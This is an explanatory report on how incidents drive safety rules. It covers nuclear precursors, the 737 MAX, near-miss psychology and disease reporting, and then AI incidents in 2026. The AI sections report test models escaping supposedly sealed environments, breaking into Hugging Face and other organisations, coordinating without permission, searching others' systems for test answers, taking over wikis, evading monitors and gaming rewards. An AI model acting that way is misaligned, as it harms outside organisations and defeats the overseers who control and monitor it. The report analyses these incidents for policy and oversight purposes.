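The NRC uses a similar scale to rate faults that its inspectors blame on a plant's owner, and the rating affects how the agency responds. A "white" finding, which starts at 1 in 1,000,000, normally leads to an extra inspection. A "red" finding, which starts at 1 in 10,000, leads to a much larger inspection and draws the attention of the agency's senior managers.

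*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes how analysts assessed the 165 event reports that plants filed in 2024. They set aside 141 after a first screening, and nine of the other 24 turned out to be precursors. An inspection revealed a tenth that no plant had reported. There were 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and a simple count would have weighted all 74 equally, even though two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

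### The hole at Davis-Besse

In February 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle came loose. Nuclear Engineering International reported that boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through the lid's carbon steel, which is normally 165 mm thick. Over an area of about 16.5 square inches, only a thin stainless steel lining still held in the reactor's high-pressure water. The nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

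The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated how likely the plant had been to suffer core damage in the year before the discovery. The lining had held, but the analysts treated that as partly luck. They used expert estimates of how fast the cracks and cavity might have grown to simulate many possible histories, and counted how often the lid would have burst.

| Size of leak | Usual chance in a year | Chance with the damaged lid |
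|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 in 2,000 | 17% |
| Medium | 1 in 25,000 | 1.5% |
| Large | 1 in 200,000 | 3% |

If the lid had burst, pumps could still have protected the core by collecting the escaped water from a sump at the bottom of the building and sending it back through the reactor. But later in 2002 the owner found that loose paint and insulation could have blocked the sump. For a large leak, the analysts estimated a 20% chance of a blockage and an 80% chance that the operators would fail to recover from it. The chance of a large leak followed by both failures was therefore about 0.026 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.4% (0.026 is the 3% in the table before rounding). Smaller leaks and other failures, including a design fault in the high-pressure pumps, raised the total chance of core damage to 0.6%, six times the threshold for a significant precursor.

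The hole alone would have scored about 0.06%. The debris alone, with a sound lid, would have scored about one in a million, and the faulty pumps two or three in a million. Photographs made the hole famous, but the three faults together were about ten times as dangerous as the hole alone.

The score is imprecise, ranging from 0.3% to 3% when the analysts varied their assumptions about leaks. It also came three years after the discovery, too late to help decide whether the plant should run. NRC (2002) records that within days of hearing about the cavity, the agency required the owner to get its approval before restarting. The plant stayed shut for two years.

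A score also can't include a fault that nobody has found, so an early inspection of Davis-Besse would have been more useful than a better calculation. In late 2001 the NRC knew that nozzles at similar plants were cracking, and its staff drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The agency then let it run until mid-February. According to the 2005 analysis, six extra weeks with cracked nozzles and no other damage carried a risk of about 6 in a million. If the risk from the plant's real condition was spread evenly over the year, the risk during those six weeks was more than 100 times as high.

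As of 2024 Davis-Besse was the most recent significant precursor on the list in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024).

### A forecast of fifteen crashes

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that pushes the nose down when the aircraft seems to be climbing too steeply. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. On 7 November, in what FlightGlobal describes as a response to the crash, the FAA issued a directive reminding pilots how to handle such a fault.

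On 3 December the FAA estimated the risk that remained with the directive in force. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the Democratic majority's staff, the FAA expected a fleet of 4,800 aircraft to have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

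The estimate of fifteen crashes covers decades of flying by a fleet that mostly did not exist yet, so it is a weaker reason to ground the aircraft than it sounds. The committee puts the lifetime at 30 years, and Good Morning America puts it at about 45. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for that long, the estimate implies one crash per 10,000 to 14,000 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for the eight months until the fix would fly about 270 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash in that time was only about 2–3%. A regulator could in good faith have thought that acceptable, though it is high by the standards of airline travel.

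The estimate depended heavily on an assumption that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. If the true figure had been one in ten, the same method would have predicted about 150 crashes, and a 20–30% chance of one before July. There was already evidence that the assumption was too optimistic. FAA guidance expects pilots to react to this kind of fault within four seconds, but in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA. The Lion Air crash itself was a warning too, since about 240 aircraft had been delivered by then. Even if all of them had been flying since the FAA certified the model in March 2017, the estimate would have given at most a 4% chance of a crash by that date. (The comparison is a little unfair, because the estimate took account of the directive and the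 Lion Air pilots had never seen it.)

The National Academies found that the FAA uses its risk estimates to decide whether an aircraft is unsafe and to choose a remedy, according to FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*. In this case the FAA had already decided to require a redesign, but nobody had agreed in advance how much risk was acceptable until the redesign was complete. HSToday reports that the transport department's inspector general later concluded that the FAA had followed its usual process, which leaves much to engineers' judgement. According to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*, the guidance was more than ten years old and included no quantified data on human error.

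The estimate may not have reached the people who could have grounded the aircraft. It went to a review board in Seattle, and the committee could not establish which senior officials saw it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, said he did not know its details. In February 2019 he told members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off".

If the FAA had promised beforehand to ground any airliner model with more than a 1% chance of another fatal crash before its repair, its own estimate would have required it to ground the 737 MAX in December 2018. Many groundings under this rule would have prevented nothing, because at a true risk of 2–3%, about 97 or 98 of every 100 such models would have flown safely until their repair. Airlines and passengers might reasonably accept unnecessary groundings for a fault that could kill everyone on board, but they would have to accept the rule before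 knowing which models it would affect.

### Why close calls can reassure people

The Lion Air aircraft had nearly crashed the day before. MCAS had pushed its nose down in flight, and the crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, had switched off the motor MCAS was using. They continued to Jakarta and landed safely. The airline put the aircraft back into service, and the next crew did not know what had happened.

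Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied how people respond to such escapes in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants, some of them from NASA, evaluated the manager of an unmanned space mission who made the same questionable decisions in three versions of the story. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and in the third was saved from a serious problem by luck. People judged the lucky manager almost as favourably as the successful one and much more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

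In another experiment, participants controlled a Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through a possible storm. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive, even though everyone had the same figures for the risk of damage. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that a near miss can make a known probability feel less dangerous.

It is sometimes reasonable to find a near miss reassuring. If a safeguard stopped the accident, the event is some evidence that the safeguard works. Bahrami made a similar argument about the 737 MAX when he told the committee's staff that "pilots are part of the system". But the crew that survived had help from a third pilot, which most crews don't have.

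The way a near miss is described also affects how people respond to it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin asked people how they would prepare for a hurricane. Those who had heard only that a past storm did no damage were less inclined to protect themselves. The effect disappeared when the story included a sign of how bad the storm could have been, such as a tree that fell on a neighbour's car.

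Airlines seem to behave in the same way. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) examined the records of US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that the airlines improved after accidents and after near misses with an obvious danger, but not after near misses that looked harmless. This evidence is observational, so other differences between the events could explain part of the result, but it fits the experiments. It also suggests a practical use for precursor scores. Telling staff that an uneventful day had a 1 in 200 chance of ending in a meltdown is a way to make the danger obvious to them, as the tree on the car did.

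### Lists of events that must always be reported

If people tend to dismiss near misses, it is risky to let them choose which ones to report. Listing in advance the events that must be reported removes some of that choice. US airlines, for example, have to notify the NTSB immediately of a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt.

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, contain the best-known list of this kind. A government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of even one case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS, or human flu of a new subtype. A single case is enough because so few are expected. Smallpox no longer circulates anywhere, so one patient would mean the virus had escaped from a laboratory or someone had released it.

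No list can name a disease that nobody has seen before. For everything else, including diseases such as cholera and Ebola, officials therefore answer four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

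If two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. Notification doesn't commit anyone to a drastic response. The WHO's director-general decides separately whether to declare an international emergency, after hearing a committee of experts. The threshold for reporting can therefore be low, because a false alarm at that stage leads to little more than an investigation.

Reporting an event can still do a country great harm if others close their borders, which gives governments a reason to delay. The treaty therefore lets the WHO act on unofficial information too. On 31 December 2019, its office in China noticed a public statement by Wuhan's health authorities about cases of pneumonia. The WHO asked for details the next day and received some on 3 January. It declared an emergency on 30 January, a week after its experts had failed to agree on whether to do so. The WHO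 had learned of the outbreak early, but the four questions did not settle how strongly to respond.

Someone also has to check events against the list. The NRC must tell Congress about certain serious events involving radioactive material, including some in hospitals. An event at North Kansas City Hospital in fiscal year 2023 met the criteria, but the NRC did not identify it until July 2025, a delay it blamed on a staff oversight.

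### Investigators who don't write the rules

Regulators are badly placed to find out alone what a reported event reveals, because they may have helped cause it. When the FAA assessed the risk of letting the 737 MAX fly, it was assessing a plane it had certified itself. The NTSB's account of the Washington collision began with the FAA's failures.

Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the transport department in 1975 for this reason. The board determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it can't impose them. The department must reply to a recommendation within 90 days but may refuse it. Courts may not use the board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it a little easier for companies and crews to be candid.

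The NRC has a weaker separation, because its event analysts and licensing staff work in the same agency. According to the NRC programme description, the commissioners instructed in 1998 that the assessment of operating events should "remain independent of licensing functions". This protects the analysts from colleagues who approved the plant, but both groups still answer to the same commissioners.

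Separating investigation from regulation also has drawbacks. Investigators who don't bear the cost of carrying out a recommendation can ask for too much, as the FAA believed the NTSB had done over child seats. Independent investigations are also slow. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash took a year, and a second plane of the same model crashed less than five months after the first. Independent investigators can decide what a permanent rule should address, but the regulator needs another basis for deciding what may operate in the meantime.

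### When a new requirement has to justify its cost

The NRC's backfit rule governs the last step, turning a finding into a requirement. A backfit is a change that the agency imposes on a plant it has already licensed. The NRC normally has to show that the change would substantially increase safety and that the extra protection justifies the cost.

Suppose a new filter would lower the chance of a large radioactive release by 1 in 100,000 a year for 20 years, and such a release would expose the population to a million person-rem. (One person-rem is a radiation dose of one rem to one person.) In 2022 the NRC set the value of avoiding a person-rem at $5,200. The filter's expected health benefit is then 20 × 0.00001 × 1,000,000 × $5,200, or about $1 million before discounting, plus the value of any property damage it prevents. If the filter costs $5 million, it probably fails the cost-benefit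 test. If an accident shows that releases are ten times as likely as engineers had thought, the benefit rises to about $10 million and the filter passes. Under this rule, a disaster can change the requirements, but only by changing the risk estimate.

The NRC can, however, ignore cost when a change brings a plant into line with existing requirements, when the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, or when the agency redefines adequate protection. The term has no numerical definition, so the commissioners have wide discretion.

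In March 2012, after the Fukushima disaster, the NRC ordered all US plants to keep portable pumps, generators and other equipment for surviving a long loss of power, and ordered those with containments like Fukushima's to install reliable vents. It justified both orders as necessary for adequate protection. A third order required better gauges for the water level in the pools that hold spent fuel. The commissioners exempted that order from the backfit rule instead of justifying it as necessary for adequate protection.

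There was a good argument for bypassing the cost test. The test relies on estimates of risk, and Fukushima had just shown how much such estimates can leave out. Portable equipment helps against many causes of a power loss, including ones that nobody has modelled. The case for the gauges is harder to judge. During the accident, officials wrongly feared that one of Fukushima's fuel pools had boiled dry. A gauge would have let them concentrate on the reactors, a benefit that a calculation of radiation doses largely misses. But if an agency can exempt a measure whenever the test seems too narrow, the test does little to limit what it can require.

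The commissioners became less willing to impose new requirements as time passed after the accident. NRC staff proposed filters for the vents at 31 reactors. The calculated benefits did not cover the cost, but the staff argued that factors outside the calculation justified the filters. In 2013 the commissioners declined to order them and asked for more study, and in 2015 they dropped the idea. In 2019 they voted three to two against a general requirement for plants to protect their emergency equipment from newly calculated flood and earthquake hazards, which left the agency to deal with those hazards plant by plant. Some of this change was reasonable, because once a plant has portable pumps, each further measure removes less risk. But the new flood and earthquake studies had less influence on the general rules than the tsunami in Japan did, even though the studies were evidence about particular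 American sites and the tsunami was not.

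## Which AI incidents have changed the rules, and do they track the harm?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models were attempting a very hard cybersecurity test in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. They ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its released products. They found a way out, shared discoveries with one another and searched other companies' computers for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face but did not affect OpenAI customers' data.

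The known damage was small, but the breach showed that models could get around technical controls and work together without permission. Like the accident at Three Mile Island, it had precursors. In late May a team at OpenAI saw a model exchanging messages and using the internet against the rules. In early July the models' activity caused an outage, but the people handling it did not know what the messages meant, and testing resumed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several such signs.

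### A wave of discoveries

Other breaches soon became public. The table lists those with known dates, mostly from Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Whose models, and where | When it happened | When it became public | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at Hugging Face | July 2026 | 16–21 July | Hugging Face detected an intrusion, and OpenAI traced it to its own models |
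| Anthropic, at three organisations | April 2026 onwards | 30 July | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident | January 2026 | 9 September | Anthropic found more records while preparing them for outside investigators |
| Google, at three companies | May 2026 | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal asked Google about it |
| OpenAI, at an Australian government statistics site | 18 June 2026 | 24 September | Australia's prime minister announced it |

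Most of these breaches happened before the one at Hugging Face but became public after it. The alarming reports between July and September therefore came mainly from people looking harder, and are poor evidence that models became more dangerous during those months.

People outside the companies found some of the episodes. Independent researchers discovered roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Days later Fortune (2026) reported activity on more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Victims were not a reliable source of reports either, since two of the organisations that Anthropic's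 models broke into had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

The breaches are also not all independent. The incidents at Anthropic and Google, and one that Meta disclosed on 5 August, all involved tests built or run by the same contractor, Irregular. In Anthropic's and Meta's cases, a set-up mistake had left a supposedly sealed environment connected to the internet. Like the three meltdowns at Fukushima, these incidents are weaker evidence than unrelated failures would be. OpenAI's models, by contrast, broke out of an environment that OpenAI had tried to seal.

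### What the companies changed

OpenAI made the quickest changes. It quarantined the model mainly responsible, paused reinforcement learning (training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards) on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also began requiring automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

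OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But the company had used the investigation to improve its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the estimate has the same weakness as the retrospective tests on Harold Shipman's records.

After more disclosures in September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. Two days later it announced that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) calls this a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company had chosen not to release the model. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks,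 and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI based the decision on what researchers had found in the new model, though the breach may have made the company stricter about what it would accept.

Anthropic's changes are easier to date, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separates those made after the incidents from earlier ones.

| Before July 2026 | After the incidents |
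|---|---|
| Undid three days of a model's training in February, after signs that it was learning to game its rewards | Paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own |
| Froze changes to its training environments for about a month from April, and flagged more than 10% of them as faulty | Paused the riskier training environments for several weeks |
| Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Added a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person |

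The earlier changes were prompted by accumulated evidence, not a disaster. Anthropic's monitors were flagging faulty training environments faster than staff could fix them, so the company stopped and rebuilt its review process. But this work missed the evaluations, especially those run by contractors, where Anthropic mostly checked only a sample of the records afterwards. The breaches happened outside the areas where the company had been collecting statistics and making improvements.

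Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had been told they had no internet access and repeatedly described their environment as simulated. By September Anthropic (2026) had concluded that the models were partly at fault, because they had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. A rule based on the July diagnosis would have required better-sealed tests without addressing the models' behavior.

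### What governments changed

Members of Congress responded with bills, none of which had become federal law by early December. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) describes three of them and notes that AI bills had made little progress that session. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports a fourth, on liability. Two other measures in the table date from 2025, well before the breach.

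| Measure | What it would do | When it appeared | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Give independent organisations a role in verifying AI systems | Early 2025 | Passed by the state legislature by early September 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI | September 2025 | Introduced |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models | July 2026 | Introduced |
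| Warner bill | Create independent bodies to vet companies that sell AI agents | By early September 2026 | Introduced |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have a federal agency write security standards for organisations that use agents, voluntary for most | 3 September 2026 | Introduced |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Make developers and operators liable for hacking by their agents | By 1 October 2026 | Introduced |

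CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* covers the California bill's passage through the legislature. The breach can't have caused either of the older measures, but it gave their supporters a new argument. Senator Blumenthal (2026), who co-sponsored the Risk Evaluation Act, cited the incident in a 9 September letter to OpenAI as proof that the bill's independent oversight was necessary. Even the Lieu–Moran bill was probably in preparation beforehand, since its sponsors unveiled it only two days after OpenAI's announcement.

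Several of the bills would have done little to stop the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's security staff did not connect their models to it until 20 July, about a week after the intrusion, and by then they had already begun to stop the test runs. Officials with the power to order a shutdown could not have acted sooner unless they had known more than the company did. The Stop Rogue AI Act is about organisations that use agents, but this breach began inside a developer's own test. Tests before release might not have helped, because a research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible. Liability could have given the company a reason to watch its tests more closely, though nobody can check whether it would have.

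Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI testing group Apollo Research, made a better-aimed proposal. He told a Senate hearing on 30 September that evaluations should be compulsory during development and internal use, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The Republicans on the panel were divided. Josh Hawley, its chairman, wanted companies to answer for reckless design, while Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China. A day earlier, AI executives had signed a statement at the White House calling for "layers of controls and audits". President Trump called it "morally binding", which means it can't be enforced in court.

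By December some members of the House doubted that new laws were needed. At a subcommittee hearing on 2 December, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, pointed out that fraud, theft and unauthorised access to computers are already illegal, and asked where existing law fell short. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that one witness, Neil Chilson, thought the Federal Trade Commission could use its existing powers to police developers' security. Others asked for compulsory safeguards and wider reporting of incidents.

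The Senate hearing had already partly answered Burlison's question. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told the senators that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. That standard is hard to apply when a company did not know what its model was doing. The delays in disclosure suggest another gap. Google's breaches stayed secret for about four months and the Australian one for three, though some laws require developers to report incidents above a certain severity.

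In the European Union, the breaches gave regulators a reason to use a law that already existed. Under a timetable that legislators fixed in 2024, the AI Act gave the European Commission power from 2 August 2026 to investigate and fine the makers of general-purpose models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

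### Did the breach change public opinion?

The breach drew wide attention from officials and AI companies, but perhaps less from voters. The research firm Engagious tested political messages about AI on groups of liberal and conservative men and women in late July and again in August. Most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face incident before their session, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

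In July the firm's script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. These warnings persuaded liberals fairly well and conservatives much less. In August the firm replaced them with the story of the breach, and both groups found the same risks far more plausible, as theories of focusing events predict. But the policies on offer were already popular without that story. Participants in July supported all six, including compulsory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

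These results need some caution because the summary doesn't name a client or give the number of participants. Its stated main finding is that a "compelling narrative" exists in support of safety rules, so the firm seems to have been looking for persuasive messages. The firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the Hugging Face story.

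### How often did models break out?

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes Anthropic's first review, gives a rare example of a breach count reported with the number of test runs searched. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents, or about 2 per 100,000 runs. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few incidents, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 6 per 100,000.

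Here too, the rate depends on whether incidents or runs are counted. One incident consisted of four runs that attacked the same organisation, so the incidents involved six runs in total, or about 4 per 100,000. Those four runs had the same flawed set-up, so counting them separately would exaggerate how much evidence there is.

The fourth incident can't be added to the first count of three in 141,006, because it came from records that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of many kinds. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, roughly 2,500 times lower than the first rate. Both rates are correct, but most of the additional records came from work in which a model had little reason or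 opportunity to attack anyone.

Neither figure measures how often Claude would do this in ordinary customer use, because the test conditions were different. The models had instructions to break into a computer and were wrongly told that they had no internet access. They also ran without the released products' safeguards, which Anthropic says would have blocked the behaviour.

But a low overall rate can also be too reassuring. When Anthropic recreated the most serious incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Two newer models did so in about 30%. Suppose a model meets such a situation once in 40,000 runs and does harm in 80% of those cases. Its overall rate is then 2 per 100,000, yet anyone who gives it that situation every day should expect harm on most days. (The simulation may exaggerate the danger, because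 the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.)

In late September, Mills (2026) reported a much larger number in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The sources counted any episode in which a model took steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, such as escaping a test environment, hijacking a website or trying to avoid a monitor. The count included failed attempts. Some incidents took place in tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, and most are not known to have harmed anyone.

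That total is compatible with Anthropic's four incidents because it counts something different. It also depends on how much testing the companies do, so a regulator who judged companies by such totals would punish the ones that test the most. In one set of experiments, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs on tasks it could not solve any other way. A million runs at that rate would produce 15,000 incidents.

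The total still gives some indication of how common the underlying behaviour is. Some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face breach as a one-off, according to Mills. Thousands of smaller attempts make it hard to accept that the tendency to break rules, at least, is isolated. The total doesn't measure how often such attempts succeed against a well-sealed system.

### Chatbot harms without a breach

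The breaches affected a small number of organisations, but chatbots may do harm on a much larger scale, in conversations that never become news. OpenAI published estimates in October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The numbers of people below are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users, and the categories may overlap.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
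|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Without a comparison group, these figures can't show how many people ChatGPT made worse. About one American adult in 20 has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so some users would have such thoughts anyway. Signs as rare as those in the table are also hard to count. If a detector wrongly flagged only one healthy user in a thousand, it would produce about 800,000 false cases a week, more than the estimate for psychosis and mania.

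In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for a subtler harm, using an automated classifier to find those that could leave people less able to think or act for themselves. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs about reality, for example by confirming a delusion, in about one conversation in 1,300. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's values in about one in 2,100, and of pushing the user to act against those values in about one in 6,000.

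At the first of these rates, 141,006 conversations would include about 108 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs, compared with the three breaches in the same number of test runs. The two aren't equally serious, and the study measured potential rather than actual harm. But users rated the potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others on average, which suggests that a system that relies on complaints would miss many of them.

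The rules on chatbots followed individual deaths more closely than they followed these figures. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Both families sued, and the parents spoke to legislators. New York passed a law on AI companions in May 2025. California's governor signed another, SB 243, on 13 October, two weeks before OpenAI published its estimates. US senators introduced a bill to keep minors away from AI companions the day after the estimates came out, but bereaved parents had already testified at a hearing in September.

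The deaths probably also helped produce the statistics. OpenAI published its estimates two months after the Raine family sued, in an account of how it was improving ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. SB 243 also requires companies to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services, which may give regulators counts they lacked.

The deaths are useful evidence because the lawsuits revealed how the safeguards had failed. After the Raine family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safety training can become less reliable in long conversations, which a percentage of weekly users could not have shown. The resulting rules are reasonably well aimed at the harm that prompted them. SB 243 requires a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, and it requires that minors be reminded every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to a machine.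 It does much less for an adult whose chatbot gradually confirms a false belief, the most common of the severe risks that Sharma and colleagues found.

The deaths influenced the law, while OpenAI used its own figures to guide a change to its product. It estimated that an update had cut the share of responses in these conversations that fell short of its standards by 65–80%.

### What news reports show about self-driving cars

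Self-driving cars offer an unusually good test of how well the news tracks AI harms, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these official reports with the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news stories.

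From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two series barely moved together. Their correlation was 0.12, on a scale where 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means no linear relationship. Late reporting did not explain the mismatch. Shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant. (The paper gives the period as 85 months, but its dates cover 74. With either number, the data make a correlation above about 0.35 unlikely.)

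Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", as epidemiologists do for a disease. The two sources put a month in the same phase only 15% of the time, when chance alone would produce about 10%. Some disagreement was inevitable because the database had no incidents in 54% of the months, while the state had at least one collision every month, so the two could have agreed in at most 46% of them. A separate search for lasting shifts found three in the news series and five in the state's, and only two coincided.

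Some of the disagreement may come from comparing different vehicles. The news series seems to include crashes of Teslas under human supervision and a few incidents outside California, which the state's reports do not cover. The low correlation therefore can't be attributed entirely to journalists' choices. But after famous fatal crashes involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018, the news series jumped to "rapid expansion" and returned to its usual level within six to twelve months.

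Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents involving the cars stayed almost flat, but incidents per million miles driven fell by an average of 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues infer that growing use, not rising danger, accounts for the number of incidents.

It is plausible that the cars became safer, but the mileage figures are weak evidence for it. If the true rate had not changed, chance would still produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time. The incidents also appear to come from the database, so the rate could have fallen only because reporters lost interest in minor crashes as robotaxis became familiar.

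The paper's remedy is to have experts interpret the reports. To test this, the researchers picked out the main changes in California using only the database and their general knowledge. They chose Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. The choices were sensible, but the researchers already knew the industry's history. A fairer test would ask experts to identify such changes as they happen.

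Abraham and colleagues also applied their method to 296 incidents involving deepfakes, realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI, for which no official count exists. They estimated exposure from the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The risk adjusted for exposure and public interest rose in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, while the unadjusted count did not surge until 2023. If the adjustment is right, anyone watching the raw count would have noticed the rise about a year late. However, GitHub users' approval of a program is a crude measure of how many people use it to commit fraud.

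Their formal rules classified the latest period as "endemic and mitigated". The researchers overrode this and called it "unmitigated", because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk. They may well be right, but the result depends heavily on the judgement of whoever interprets the data. The press can also pick up such judgements quickly. Four days after the incident database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model", The Guardian ran a headline that attributed a similar claim to a "study".

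California's mileage reports let people check claims about self-driving cars, but there is no real equivalent for AI agents. Anthropic's count of 141,006 test runs comes closer than most, though the company chose which runs to include and whether to publish the total.

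## What trigger rule would suit an agreed AI safety specification?

California collects self-driving cars' mileage as well as their crashes, but its incident reports on general AI models don't require a comparable measure of use. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, obliges developers of the most capable ("frontier") models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the text on CounselStack, a report must give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. It doesn't have to say how many tasks the model had run, so the state can't calculate an incident rate from these reports.

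### The triggers that exist now

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out what counts as an incident under the main laws. The table adds the thresholds that AI companies set for themselves.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model's dangerous deception of its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
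| New York's RAISE Act | The same events as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| Companies' capability thresholds | Test results that reach a level the company named in advance | Usually before release |

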